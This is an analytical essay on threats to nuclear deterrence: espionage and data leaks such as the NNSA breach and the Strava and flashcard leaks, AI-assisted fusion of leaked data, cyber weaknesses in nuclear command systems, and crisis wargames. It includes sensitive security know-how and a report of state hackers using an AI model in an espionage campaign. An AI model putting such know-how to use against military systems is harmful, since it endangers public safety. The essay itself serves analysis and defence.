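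In July 2025 other hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint, a program for sharing documents, to enter about 400 organisations, including the NNSA. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft named three Chinese groups. The Energy Department said it was "minimally impacted". Quartz's *A Microsoft software flaw gave hackers access* says the hackers reportedly took no classified or sensitive data from the NNSA.

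They also reached the agency's Kansas City plant. Press reports say that the plant makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Honeywell, which operates it, says in *Federal Solutions* that the plant makes about 85 per cent of such parts for national defence systems. The department confirmed to the press that the breach affected "a very small number of systems", which it later restored, according to ExecutiveBiz.

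Accounts of the Kansas City breach differ on who was responsible and when it happened. Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, which summarises an investigation by CSO Online, dates it to August and suggests that either Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals were responsible. Eberly, in *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, dates it to July and says the intruders reportedly reached only office systems. ExecutiveBiz dates it to 18 July, the same day that the attack on the NNSA began, according to Quartz. Since the plant belongs to the NNSA, some of these reports may describe the same intrusion.

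Even a much worse theft from the NNSA would probably not reveal where American weapons are. The agency builds warheads, but the navy and air force operate the submarines, missiles and bombers that carry them. The agency's most valuable secrets are designs, which might help an enemy disable or copy a weapon.

Sabotage at Kansas City would be more dangerous than theft, because a hidden fault in one part could affect every warhead that used it. An intruder would have to move from the office computers into the design or production systems, then get the faulty part past inspection. Nobody has reported this happening. The plant also has more ordinary problems with secrecy. In August 2025 Honeywell settled a separate case with the government over classified information that had reached people not authorised to see it, according to the Department of Energy's *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal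 Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC* (2025).

Intelligence Online's *Les communications de la dissuasion nucléaire française dans le viseur des cyberespions* (2026) reports that hackers close to Russian military intelligence have been studying how France keeps its strategic communications running in an emergency, and that they are specifically targeting nuclear deterrence. The report describes reconnaissance and does not establish that the hackers got in. These systems are a more worrying target than the NNSA's office computers because they are much closer to a launch order. A state that could cut those links at the right moment might delay retaliation without finding any submarines.

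### Thefts that nobody notices

The public knows about the Walker spy ring largely because Walker's former wife went to the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her noted that she was drinking vodka and judged her story not worth following up. A month later, a supervisor routinely checking inactive files noticed the report and sent it to Norfolk. According to USNI News, there is no sign that American counterintelligence knew of the ring before then.

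Organisations are often reluctant to believe that an enemy is reading their messages. The CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case* compares the Walker case with Britain's success against German naval ciphers in the Second World War. Admiral Dönitz suspected a leak, but the service that investigated was also responsible for the ciphers, so it had an incentive to find nothing wrong with them.

Successful espionage is therefore badly underrepresented in the public record. If, for illustration, each spy ring had a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year, about 60 per cent of the rings that started ten years ago would still be secret. The problem is probably worse for the thefts that matter most. Hackers who enter 400 organisations at once are likely to be detected by at least one of them, whereas a service that has broken into one nuclear command network would try hard to leave it undisturbed.

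Some of the people who describe known cases have reasons to exaggerate them. Prosecutors want long sentences, and retired spies want credit. Hacked agencies have reasons to understate what happened, and outsiders usually cannot check either account.

### Papers, runs and flashcards

There is less doubt about what got out in the following leaks, because journalists found them in material that anyone could have seen. The Danish outlet Danwatch and the German magazine Der Spiegel collected about two million Russian procurement documents and reported on them in May 2025. Meduza's *Behind closed blast doors* (2025) says the documents included hundreds of blueprints of missile force sites at Yasny, near the border with Kazakhstan, with floor plans for two missile regiments and lists of building materials.

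Russia had tightened its procurement rules and created a closed database for approved contractors. But officials kept attaching sensitive papers to public tenders, and journalists found blueprints there as late as mid-2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in Unprecedented Security Breach* (2025).

Russia can change the locks and the guards' routines at these sites much more easily than the walls, tunnels and cables. *Russian nuclear facilities discovered exposed on the Internet*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), cautions that outsiders don't know how closely the builders followed the plans.

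The papers add little for an attacker with nuclear missiles. The regiments' missiles are in silos, whose positions were already visible from space, and a warhead that lands close enough will destroy a silo whatever its layout. The plans would be much more useful to saboteurs, who could use them to work out how to cut a base's power or trap its staff. Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases, four days after the investigation appeared, showed that a small team could get drones close to a nuclear base. To prevent retaliation, however, saboteurs would have to disable many bases at once.

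The French navy's four SSBNs are based at Île Longue, near Brest, where more than 2,000 people must pass security checks and hand in their phones. *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) summarises a *Le Monde* investigation, which found that the guards had overlooked smartwatches. Sailors recorded runs on the base, and their watches later uploaded them to Strava, a fitness app where many had public profiles under their real names. *Secret data on submarines accidentally disclosed through Strava jogging app in France* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) reports that more than 450 users had been active at the base over ten years.

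Gaps between the runs that officers posted on Strava revealed French nuclear submarine patrols. NDTV's *Strava Fitness App Leads To Massive Security Breach On French Nuclear Submarines* reports that three officers stopped posting on 3 February 2023 and started again on 25 March. One of them wrote on returning that he had spent more than two and a half months at sea. That is longer than the seven-week gap, so the method seems to give only rough dates.

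The navy admitted "a problematic situation" but saw no major risk. The armed forces ministry, answering Gosselin's parliamentary question *Strava*, said that the data could at most show afterwards when a submarine had moved. It said the data could not be used to predict a movement, reveal the route, or distinguish a patrol from a training trip. Submarines also leave Brest on the surface and dive only in the open sea, so anyone watching the harbour could see them leave.

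The ministry is probably right about the route, but "afterwards" could mean quite soon after the boat leaves. Suppose three members of a crew each post a run every three days on average, at random times. Any one of them would post nothing in about 4 per cent of ten-day periods, but all three would be silent in only about one such period in 22,000. Someone following their accounts could therefore be fairly sure within ten days that the boat had left. It could be 2,200 kilometres away by then, travelling at 5 knots.

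Dates from past patrols are more useful because they show how long a boat usually stays out and when another might replace it. An enemy submarine could use them to decide when to wait off Brest. The navy can make past dates a less reliable guide by varying its schedule.

The runs also identify the sailors and may show where they live, which exposes them to the kind of blackmail that Shaw and colleagues feared for missile crews. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a 2022 case in which Strava data singled out 100 people at six secret Israeli bases. Le Télégramme, a local newspaper, reported on the use of Strava at Île Longue in 2018, but apparently little had changed by 2025. France 24's *StravaLeaks* reports that the navy has since punished the 16 people involved.

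Some American soldiers who guarded nuclear bombs in Europe made flashcards on public study websites to memorise long security procedures. Bellingcat's *US Soldiers Expose Nuclear Weapons Secrets Via Flashcard Apps* (2021) used searches for publicly known terms to find cards from all six bases that reportedly store the bombs. The cards gave camera positions, patrol frequencies and the secret words guards would use to signal that they were being threatened. Some had been online since 2013.

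One set of flash cards listed 11 storage vaults at Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands and identified the five that were "hot", meaning they held bombs, according to AFP's *Nuclear flash cards* (2021). The air force can replace a secret word in a day and move bombs between vaults in perhaps a few nights, but it can't easily move the vaults.

This leak did make particular weapons easier to destroy, since an attacker with conventional missiles could aim at five vaults instead of 11. A nuclear attacker would gain much less, because one or two warheads could wreck the base. The American second strike does not depend on these bombs, as the United States has SSBNs at sea. Hans Kristensen told Bellingcat that safety comes from "effective security, not secrecy". That makes sense for bombs in a guarded vault, but an SSBN has no comparable protection if an enemy learns where it is.

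### Putting the fragments together with AI

The volume of secret material used to help protect it, because people had to copy, carry and read it. Walker calculated that photographing just 20 of the hundreds of messages he saw on each watch would have taken more than 100 rolls of film in six months, and at first everything he left for the KGB had to fit inside a drinks can. Jonathan Pollard, who spied on the United States for Israel, handed over an estimated 1.2 million pages, which people then had to read.

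AI removes much of that work. Reading two million Russian procurement documents at one a minute would take a person about 18 years of full-time work. In a small fraction of that time, a language model can translate them, pick out the floor plans and list every document that mentions the same building. It can also search for meaning rather than exact words, so it may link a tender for blast doors to a missile site even if the clerk who wrote it avoided the word "missile".

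There is some direct evidence that spies already use AI this way. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The group used the model for most of the work, including sorting stolen data by intelligence value. The model's output contained mistakes, and sometimes presented public information as secret. No nuclear force is known to have been a target.

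Combining different sources can reveal more than any of them does alone. *StravaLeaks* (Bourdon and Schirer, 2026) described how journalists at Le Monde had located 18,000 French military personnel through the fitness app Strava. The French ministry judged such leaks harmless one at a time, but they could be much more revealing if an intelligence service combined them with phone records, stolen personnel files and satellite pictures. AI would let it do this every day for every nuclear base in a country.

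A long chain of inference is unreliable because every link must be right. If an AI system links an account on a running app to a sailor, the sailor to a crew, the crew to a boat and the boat to a patrol, and each link is 95 per cent likely to be right, the whole chain is right about 81 per cent of the time. That is good enough for choosing whom to watch or bribe, but not for aiming a missile. Independent evidence, such as several members of the same crew going silent together, can raise the odds.

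Defenders can also plant false information. A navy could give its sailors' fitness watches to colleagues on shore, who would keep posting runs while the submarine was away. AI could write thousands of fake tender documents at almost no cost. An intelligence service would then need another source, such as a human spy, to tell which information was real.

Fitness-app data and satellite images can together reveal the position of a ship on the surface, as happened with the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. In March 2026 a sailor ran laps on the carrier north-west of Cyprus, and the route appeared on Strava. Le Monde found the ship in a satellite image taken about an hour later, roughly six kilometres from the run, according to Gizmodo's *Strava's Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier*. An hour-old position that accurate would be very valuable to an attacker.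 The same method would not locate a submerged SSBN, because its crew's watches cannot upload anything until they are back on shore.

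## Audits, failures and tests of nuclear command systems

An attacker who cannot find a submarine might still try to keep its crew from receiving an order. Most of the steps between a warning and a launch now use software, so a cyber operation could in principle block one of them without destroying anything.

*On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American NC3, describes the "always/never rule", which requires that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These requirements can conflict, because a code that blocks an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one if something goes wrong with it.

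Merely delaying warnings, decisions or orders could be enough, as Lieber's co-author Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, points out.

The delay an attacker needs depends on the target. For a silo missile that relies on launch on warning, the order must arrive in less than half an hour, while a submarine at sea can wait weeks for it. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance each hour of blocking every channel to a submarine. The chance of blocking them all for a day is about 29 per cent, and for a week about 0.02 per cent. This calculation treats the hours as independent, so it understates the attacker's chances if the attacker has also bombed the transmitters. Even so, the same intrusion could be decisive against silos but nearly useless against submarines.

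### What American auditors found

*Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. The report followed an 18-month study by a 24-member task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Much of the evidence came from the Defense Department's own exercises, in which small teams playing the enemy, using tools that anyone could download, typically caused so much disruption that organisers had to restart the exercise without them.

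The task force found that the department regularly checked its nuclear forces for reliability, but that nobody had tested most of the systems from end to end against the most capable attackers. It defined these as the few states, including Russia and China, that can spend years and billions of dollars creating weaknesses in well-protected systems. A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the problem for land-based missiles. The task force did not find that the systems would fail under such an attack.

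The task force still expected deterrence to hold, because only a few states could mount such an attack, they had much to lose, and the United States would know who had done it. This reasoning is partly circular, because fear of retaliation protects the command system only if the attacker thinks the ability to retaliate would survive the attack.

The task force wanted Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, to take responsibility for keeping the weapons and their command system usable through a cyber attack. According to Hays, Strategic Command's commander now leads the whole NC3 enterprise, but too many duties remain divided among other organisations. Congress has required Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess the system's cyber resilience every year. The results are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether these assessments amount to the end-to-end tests the task force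 found missing. Federal News Network reports that a later task force advised against making new nuclear weapons "networked by default".

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at weapons more broadly in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). It drew on reports by Defense Department test teams that attacked weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the weapons had flaws that could have stopped them from doing their job. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day.

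The testers were also hard to notice, which matters because an intruder in a nuclear command system might have to stay hidden for years. One team worked undetected for several weeks. Another team made a system crash, but the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed. A third system gave warnings so constantly that its operators had stopped paying attention to them. One programme had fixed only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier test.

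GAO named no weapons, so these results don't show how vulnerable nuclear forces in particular are. Engineers may also have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. But the tests were short and fairly simple, and probably missed most of the flaws. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic. They may have been right about some attackers, since one system kept out remote intruders and failed only against people with physical access. Guards and background checks make such access much harder at a nuclear site, but the spy John Walker had a clearance and ran an SSBN's radio room.

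The department had begun to tighten its policies in about 2014. In a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that programmes were doing more testing, but three of the five contracts it examined contained no cybersecurity requirements when the department awarded them.

GAO's later work on the NNSA, the agency that builds American warheads, examined how the agency managed cyber risks rather than trying to break into its systems. *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) checked whether the agency and its seven main contractors followed six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cyber risks and monitoring them continuously.

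| Type of system | What GAO found in 2022 | What the NNSA has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers, including those used to design weapons | NNSA fully followed four practices, contractors three | Revised its monitoring plans and assigned missing responsibilities, 2024 |
| Factory equipment and building controls | NNSA fully followed none | Worked out what resources it needs, 2024 |
| Computers in weapons or in contact with them | NNSA followed most, but had no strategy for cyber risks | Wrote a strategy, 2023 |

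Three of the seven contractors did not think they had to check their subcontractors' security. GAO made nine recommendations. In May 2023 it noted that the NNSA had not fully carried out any of them, but it now lists all nine as implemented. Most of the changes are to plans, directives and guidance, which don't show how well the systems would withstand an attack. Hackers got into the NNSA through SharePoint in July 2025, ten months after the agency issued its new security directive, though they reportedly took nothing classified.

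The warheads may be among the safest parts of the system. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023) reports that, according to NNSA officials, current weapons generally contain little vulnerable computing because they are old. Newer ones, due to enter the stockpile after 2030, may contain more. NNSA knew much less about its factories, which might have hundreds of thousands of computerised devices, and was still preparing to inventory them.

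No audit in this series shows whether a launch order would get through. Russia and China publish nothing comparable, and the armies and navies of poorer nuclear states have less to spend on protection.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American land-based missile force at the time.

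Five underground launch centres share control of 50 missiles. Each is responsible for ten but can monitor all 50, so the failure of one centre should not matter much. In this case, a fault in one centre disrupted communications for all five. Investigators blamed a circuit card that was not properly seated in a computer, and found no sign of an attack.

During the failure, the crews could not check the missiles' condition or launch them in the usual way, and the Air Force sent guards to inspect the silos. The missiles were undamaged, and the other 400 land-based missiles, the submarines and the bombers were unaffected. Officials said the president could still have launched the 50 affected missiles, because a special aircraft can send commands to the silos by radio. But such an aircraft may be on the ground when a crisis begins, and in a surprise attack it might have only minutes to take off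 and send the commands before the silos were hit.

The accident shows that a small fault can defeat several backups at once if they share equipment. It is weaker evidence about hackers, since it doesn't show that an outsider could have caused the same fault or made it last. However, Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in The New York Times in 2017 that a review President Obama ordered after the accident found a more serious weakness, which had gone unnoticed for many years and could have let a cyber attack put the missiles out of action for days or weeks. Blair added that the government had since corrected it. If he is right, the accident exposed a danger that routine checks had missed, but the public has only his account of it.

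### North Korea's failed tests

The best-known reported attempt to disable a nuclear state's missiles by cyber attack involved test launches. In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times that three years earlier Obama had ordered the Pentagon to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. The military calls such methods "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a left-to-right timeline.

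The main evidence that the attacks worked was the record of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile. Seven of its eight tests in 2016 failed, by the usual count. But Sanger and Broad acknowledged that poor manufacturing or incompetence might explain the failures. Jeffrey Lewis, the researcher who helped identify China's silos, was more sceptical, pointing out that most of North Korea's missile tests in those years succeeded and that new missiles often fail.

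The number of failures can't show whether the Musudan tests were sabotaged. If each test had an even chance of failing, seven or more failures in eight would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, which looks suspicious. But if a hurried new design fails 70 per cent of the time, that many failures would happen about a quarter of the time. A single design flaw can also cause repeated failures until engineers find it. And the Musudan attracted attention because it had the worst record of several missiles, so that record may be partly bad luck.

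North Korea successfully flight-tested two types of intercontinental missile in 2017, so any sabotage had at most delayed the programme or affected only some of its missiles.

Even if sabotage of missile tests were proven, it would be weak evidence that a second strike could be sabotaged. A test takes place at a known site after visible preparations, and the saboteur can see whether the missile fails. A missile in a tunnel may have no outside connection and may not fly for ten years, so the saboteur would have to plant a fault that survived maintenance and could not check it before a war. If North Korea did suspect interference, it also had a reason to inspect its missiles more carefully, which is the usual drawback of using a secret cyber capability.

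### Isolation, old machines and sealed letters

Keeping nuclear command networks separate from the internet is the most obvious defence, and it makes an attack much harder but not impossible. The Defense Science Board cites an infected flash drive that led to a serious breach of the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008. It also describes how the Soviet Union bugged 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings, beginning in the late 1970s, and received every keystroke. The typewriters were not on any computer network, and the United States learned of the bugs only because of a tip from a friendly intelligence service.

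Isolation is still valuable because an intruder may be unable to send new instructions to malicious code or learn whether it is still there. In an attack timed to coincide with a missile strike, the code would then have to work without supervision, possibly years after it was planted.

Old equipment can also make a system harder to attack. Until 2019 the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks, a format from the 1970s, in a system that sends messages to nuclear forces. Such machines have no internet address to attack, and few outsiders understand them. But spare parts run out, and fewer people know how to repair the machines. Old machines also break down, and operators who are used to breakdowns may not recognise an attack.

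States also send orders by several routes. The United States uses land lines, satellites, ground radio stations, and aircraft that trail a wire antenna several kilometres long. Very low-frequency radio from these aircraft can reach a submarine a short way below the surface. A flaw in satellite software would not affect the aircraft's radio unless the two systems shared equipment or code. To block every route, an attacker would therefore need several different cyber operations to work at once, or need to combine them with jamming and bombs.

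Physical attack may be the greater danger. Press estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical command sites, compared with hundreds of weapons-related targets. Poorer states have fewer command sites, and their mobile command posts may be easier to find.

Submarines can have a last defence that works without communications. British crews can launch without a code from shore, and they carry sealed letters from the prime minister. A cyber operation that cut off communications from London might even lead a crew to think it should open its letter. The crew would have to look for other evidence first, since a long silence could also mean a broken transmitter.

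Unlike British crews, American submarine crews need a code that arrives with the launch order, so they could not launch if communications were lost completely and permanently. This requirement also prevents a crew from starting a nuclear war on its own. The United States relies on its many communication channels to make such a loss unlikely, while Britain accepts more risk of an unauthorised launch to protect a much smaller force.

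### More software in new systems

Much of American NC3 dates from the Cold War, and the United States is now replacing analogue equipment with digital. Hays expects the change to make the system faster and more resilient but also to introduce new vulnerabilities, especially to cyber attack and electronic interference.

New command systems could be much better than the old ones. Designers can build in strong encryption and software that detects unusual activity, both of which are hard to add to a machine from the 1970s. They can also give commanders more ways to send an order. GAO found that adding security late in a weapon's development costs more and works less well than planning it from the start, which is an argument for replacing old systems rather than patching them.

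New systems contain far more code than older ones, and much of it may come from commercial suppliers. They need regular updates, each of which could introduce errors or be sabotaged. Updates can also be slow, which leaves weapons in service with known flaws. One programme was supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but officials told GAO that fully testing a fix could take months because a mistake might be catastrophic.

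The designers' most important choice is probably how much to connect. A commander would like one network that combines warning data, weather, the state of the forces and the latest intelligence, but each useful connection gives an intruder another way in. Modernisation could also make backups less independent if a satellite terminal, a bunker and an aircraft all ran the same software, much as the five launch centres in Wyoming depended on shared communications.

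### Spying that looks like an attack

Connections between nuclear and conventional forces create another danger. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that many command systems serve both. For example, American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and help defend against conventional ones, and some communications satellites carry messages for both kinds of force.

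An enemy in a conventional war therefore has ordinary military reasons to spy on or disable these systems. Suppose China broke into an American satellite network to learn about ship movements in the Pacific. If the United States found the intrusion, it could not easily tell what China wanted, because access that allows an intruder to copy data may also allow them to delete it, and an attacker who planned to disable the network would begin by studying it. Acton argues that the victim might mistake spying for preparation for a nuclear attack. It might then raise its alert level or threaten to use nuclear weapons first, which China could take as a sign that the United States was about to strike.

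This is less of a problem with other kinds of spying. Photographing something from a satellite, for example, gives the spy no control over it.

Press adds that American wars since 1991 have usually begun with strikes on the enemy's radars, communications and leaders. Against a nuclear state, those strikes could damage NC3 even if Washington wanted to avoid escalation. The effect may be worst for countries such as Pakistan and North Korea, which plan to use nuclear weapons if they are losing a conventional war. They need a command system that can follow the battle and control a limited strike, so they might feel threatened even by damage that left them able to retaliate.

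Governments do not always assume the worst about an intrusion. When the United States blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds campaign, which had reached the NNSA, it imposed sanctions and expelled diplomats. But that was in peacetime, the intruders had reportedly reached only business networks, and officials had months to investigate. Acton's argument is about what leaders might conclude within an hour if they found an intrusion into a warning system during a war.

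Separate networks for nuclear and conventional forces would reduce this risk. The Defense Science Board recommended something similar for a different reason. It wanted some conventional forces to have isolated systems and no nuclear duties so that they could fight through the worst cyber attack. Separation is expensive because nuclear and conventional forces each need their own satellites and terminals. It may also remove a protection, since an enemy might hesitate to attack a shared network for fear of starting a nuclear war.

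### AI and software flaws

Finding a flaw in software used to take a skilled person days or months. AI now does much of this work. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in code. The systems examined 54 million lines of code, found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws the organisers had not known about. The average task cost about $150. Models have improved greatly since then.

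Attackers and defenders can both search code for flaws, but the owner of a nuclear command system can search all of its code before installing it, while an outsider usually doesn't have the code. This gives the defender an advantage that the owner of a public website lacks, as long as the code stays secret. But the code may leak. The Defense Science Board reported "staggering losses" of design information from the Pentagon and its contractors. Many weapons also use commercial or open-source software, which an attacker can obtain and study.

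Defenders are also slower than attackers to act on the flaws they find. An attacker can study a published security fix to learn what was wrong with the software. If an AI system could turn that flaw into an attack within a day, and a weapons programme needed three months to test and install the fix, the weapon would be exposed for nearly all of those three months. Faster testing may therefore protect nuclear command systems more than finding more flaws would.

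An attacker would still need to reach an isolated network and know how its machines were connected. In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, the hackers could tolerate Claude's mistakes because they could try dozens of organisations and needed only some of the attempts to succeed. An operation against a launch order has one target and might have to work at the first attempt.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

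Encryption keeps messages secret, and related methods prove who sent them and that nobody has changed them. A fault in a method's mathematics is more serious than an ordinary software flaw because it can affect every product that uses the method, however carefully programmed.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found such faults in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they are keeping their methods secret. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which use different mathematics and are also meant to resist quantum computers.

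Three days earlier the NSA (2026) had told the owners of "national security systems", the government's most sensitive networks, to speed up their move to the new standards. It said the discoveries by AI companies, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency and two other government bodies nevertheless saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

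Neither the companies nor the NSA has named an algorithm or stated any effect on nuclear systems. National security systems include military command networks, so the NSA's advice presumably covers NC3, but that does not mean the weaknesses exist there.

Launch orders may be less exposed than ordinary internet traffic. The NSA's advice concentrates on public-key cryptography, which lets computers that have never shared a secret communicate safely. American launch orders depend on secret codes that the government prepares and distributes in advance, so breaking a public-key method would not by itself reveal them. The networks around those orders might be more vulnerable, because a command system could use public-key methods, for example, to check that a software update is genuine or to protect the data that officers use to assess an attack.

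Recorded messages are also at risk. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A new way to break a cipher could let them read years of stored messages, as could old key lists like those Walker sold.

Changing the cryptography could be slow. New equipment for national security systems must meet the new standards from 1 January 2027, but existing equipment will take longer. The NSA warns that some devices check their software using a method built into the hardware, so their owners may have to replace the devices. That could be a particular problem for nuclear forces, which keep equipment for decades.

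The new standards may not be permanent either. In separate work published the same week, Anthropic weakened some of the mathematics behind two of them. Otto reports that Anthropic found no practical way to break the two standards but was "somewhat less confident" about them in the long run. A command system built now and meant to last until the 2070s would be safer if its owners could change its cryptography without replacing the machines.

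## Crisis games with vulnerable nuclear forces

Auditors can find a weakness in a nuclear command system, but they can't tell how a government would react if it learned of one during a crisis. Researchers study this by putting people in invented crises and recording their decisions. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, did this with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020.

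### Our State and Other State

Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of "Our State". Its equally strong neighbour, "Other State", had incited an uprising in a border region, sent in security forces and threatened to defend its gains with nuclear weapons if necessary. The team had to agree on a written plan, choosing from 16 actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack. Most teams then planned for a second, worse crisis, in which Other State had invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. Playing both took about three hours.

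The organisers varied only what they told each team about NC3. One group of teams had a cyber weapon with "a high probability of success" that would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A second group was told that Other State had such a weapon against them, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. A third group had both the weapon and the weakness, and a control group had neither. The organisers assigned these conditions at random, so any difference in behaviour between the groups should come from the conditions or from chance.

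About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Only 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts. The sessions drew naval officers in Norway and Argentina, specialists at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Indian and Pakistani experts in Bangkok, and graduate students at MIT.

### Confidence did more than fear

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about eight of the 97 teams did, and all of those that did had the cyber weapon.

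| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% (5 of 24 teams) |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% (3 of 26) |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0 of 23 |
| Neither | 28% | 0 of 24 |

The link between the cyber weapon and nuclear use is probably real. If the weapon made no difference, the eight teams would all have come from the 50 that had it well under 1 per cent of the time. The other gaps in the table are less reliable. A gap as large as the one between five teams and three would appear by chance nearly half the time, and the difference in alerts could easily be chance too.

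Most teams that had the cyber weapon used it. In the first crisis, 45 per cent of the teams with only the weapon used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that also had the weakness. Fear of a similar attack apparently held some of them back. It no longer did in the second crisis, when 82 per cent of the teams with only the weapon and 92 per cent of those with both attacked Other State's NC3. Some said they needed to buy time because their own system might already be compromised.

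The cyber weapon was also associated with plans for counterforce. In the second crisis, 43 teams described attacks on Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the cyber attack, 19 combined it with other means such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. One team intended to hack the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force Other State to surrender.

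These counts don't show which came first, because a team that had already decided to disarm its enemy would use every tool it had. Schneider and colleagues say that teams with only the cyber weapon were more likely to plan air or sea strikes on nuclear forces, but the article doesn't divide the 43 plans by condition. The surveys help a little. The reason players gave most often for using the weapon was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought a covert cyber attack was less likely to escalate the crisis than other options.

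Fear of their own weakness didn't push teams into using nuclear weapons. No team's plan gave this fear as a reason for a nuclear attack. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

The evidence for this caution comes mainly from what players said about themselves. Teams with only the weakness used no nuclear weapons, but neither did the control group, so the game can't show that the weakness reduced nuclear use. The samples in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* are also too small to rule out a serious danger. If one vulnerable team in 20 would launch, a sample of 23 would contain no launches about 31 per cent of the time.

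### Launching without orders

The weakness did lead some teams to loosen control over their weapons. They planned to let lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority, or to make retaliation automatic, so that a cyber attack could not prevent it. Schneider and colleagues write that "many" teams did this, but give examples rather than a count. The form had no box for either measure, so teams that chose one had to think of it themselves and write it in.

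One team that had both the cyber weapon and the vulnerability told some commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, and planned to tell Other State this. But nearly all teams with the same information attacked the enemy's NC3 in the second crisis. If two governments were each willing to attack the other's NC3 but would answer such an attack with nuclear weapons, a cyber attack that one considered mild could start a nuclear war. This couldn't happen in the game because nobody played Other State.

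### Which predictions survive

The results contradict the common prediction that a government will hurry to use its nuclear weapons if it fears losing control of them to a cyber attack. They fit Gartzke and Lindsay's argument better, since teams with access to the enemy's NC3 became more aggressive and teams that knew of their own weakness mostly chose caution. But nobody played the target, so the game can't test the case Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous, in which the target doesn't know about the break-in.

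The game also offers evidence on the claim that doubt deters attackers. Teams with the cyber weapon knew its effect might not last, and most used it anyway. Yet 42 of the 50 did not use nuclear weapons, even though they believed Other State was considering a nuclear attack and that they could probably block its launches. Players apparently wanted near-certainty before a nuclear strike but not before a cyber attack or an air strike on nuclear forces. This is only partly reassuring, because the other side could mistake those smaller attacks for the start of a disarming strike.

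Schneider and colleagues call the players' faith in the weapon overconfidence, which may be too harsh, since the organisers had told the players it would probably work. The organisers described the weakness in similar words but attributed them to intelligence reports and the enemy's own assessment, which gave players more room for doubt. A better sign of overconfidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon planned to use one in the second crisis, although the organisers had told them they had no access to Other State's NC3. But these teams may have done so because every team's form listed a cyber attack on nuclear command as an option.

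### Games and surveys about AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games from early 2023. The 29 players, who each had at least ten years of national security experience, played "Green State" in a crisis with "Purple State", another nuclear power. One group had an intelligence estimate of how far Purple State used AI in its military and government. The other knew that Purple State used AI but not how. Purple State followed a script and grew more aggressive each round. By the third round it had attacked Green State's early-warning radars, bomber airfields and submarine ports with conventional weapons.

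The two groups did not differ significantly in how they first responded, which parts of Purple State's military network they targeted, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the third round, players who did not know how Purple State used AI chose a stronger conventional response, hoping a show of force would end the fighting sooner.

CSIS concludes that knowledge about a rival's AI has little effect on strategy, but 29 players are too few to support this. Even if 20 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other would choose an action, a comparison of this size would usually find no significant difference. The one significant result may also be a false positive. CSIS reports about six comparisons, and if each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 26 per cent.

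Uncertainty made players cautious in one study and more forceful in the other, but the players were uncertain about different things. In Schneider and colleagues' game, vulnerable teams doubted that their own weapons would work. In the CSIS games, both sides had a secure second strike but were unsure how the enemy made decisions.

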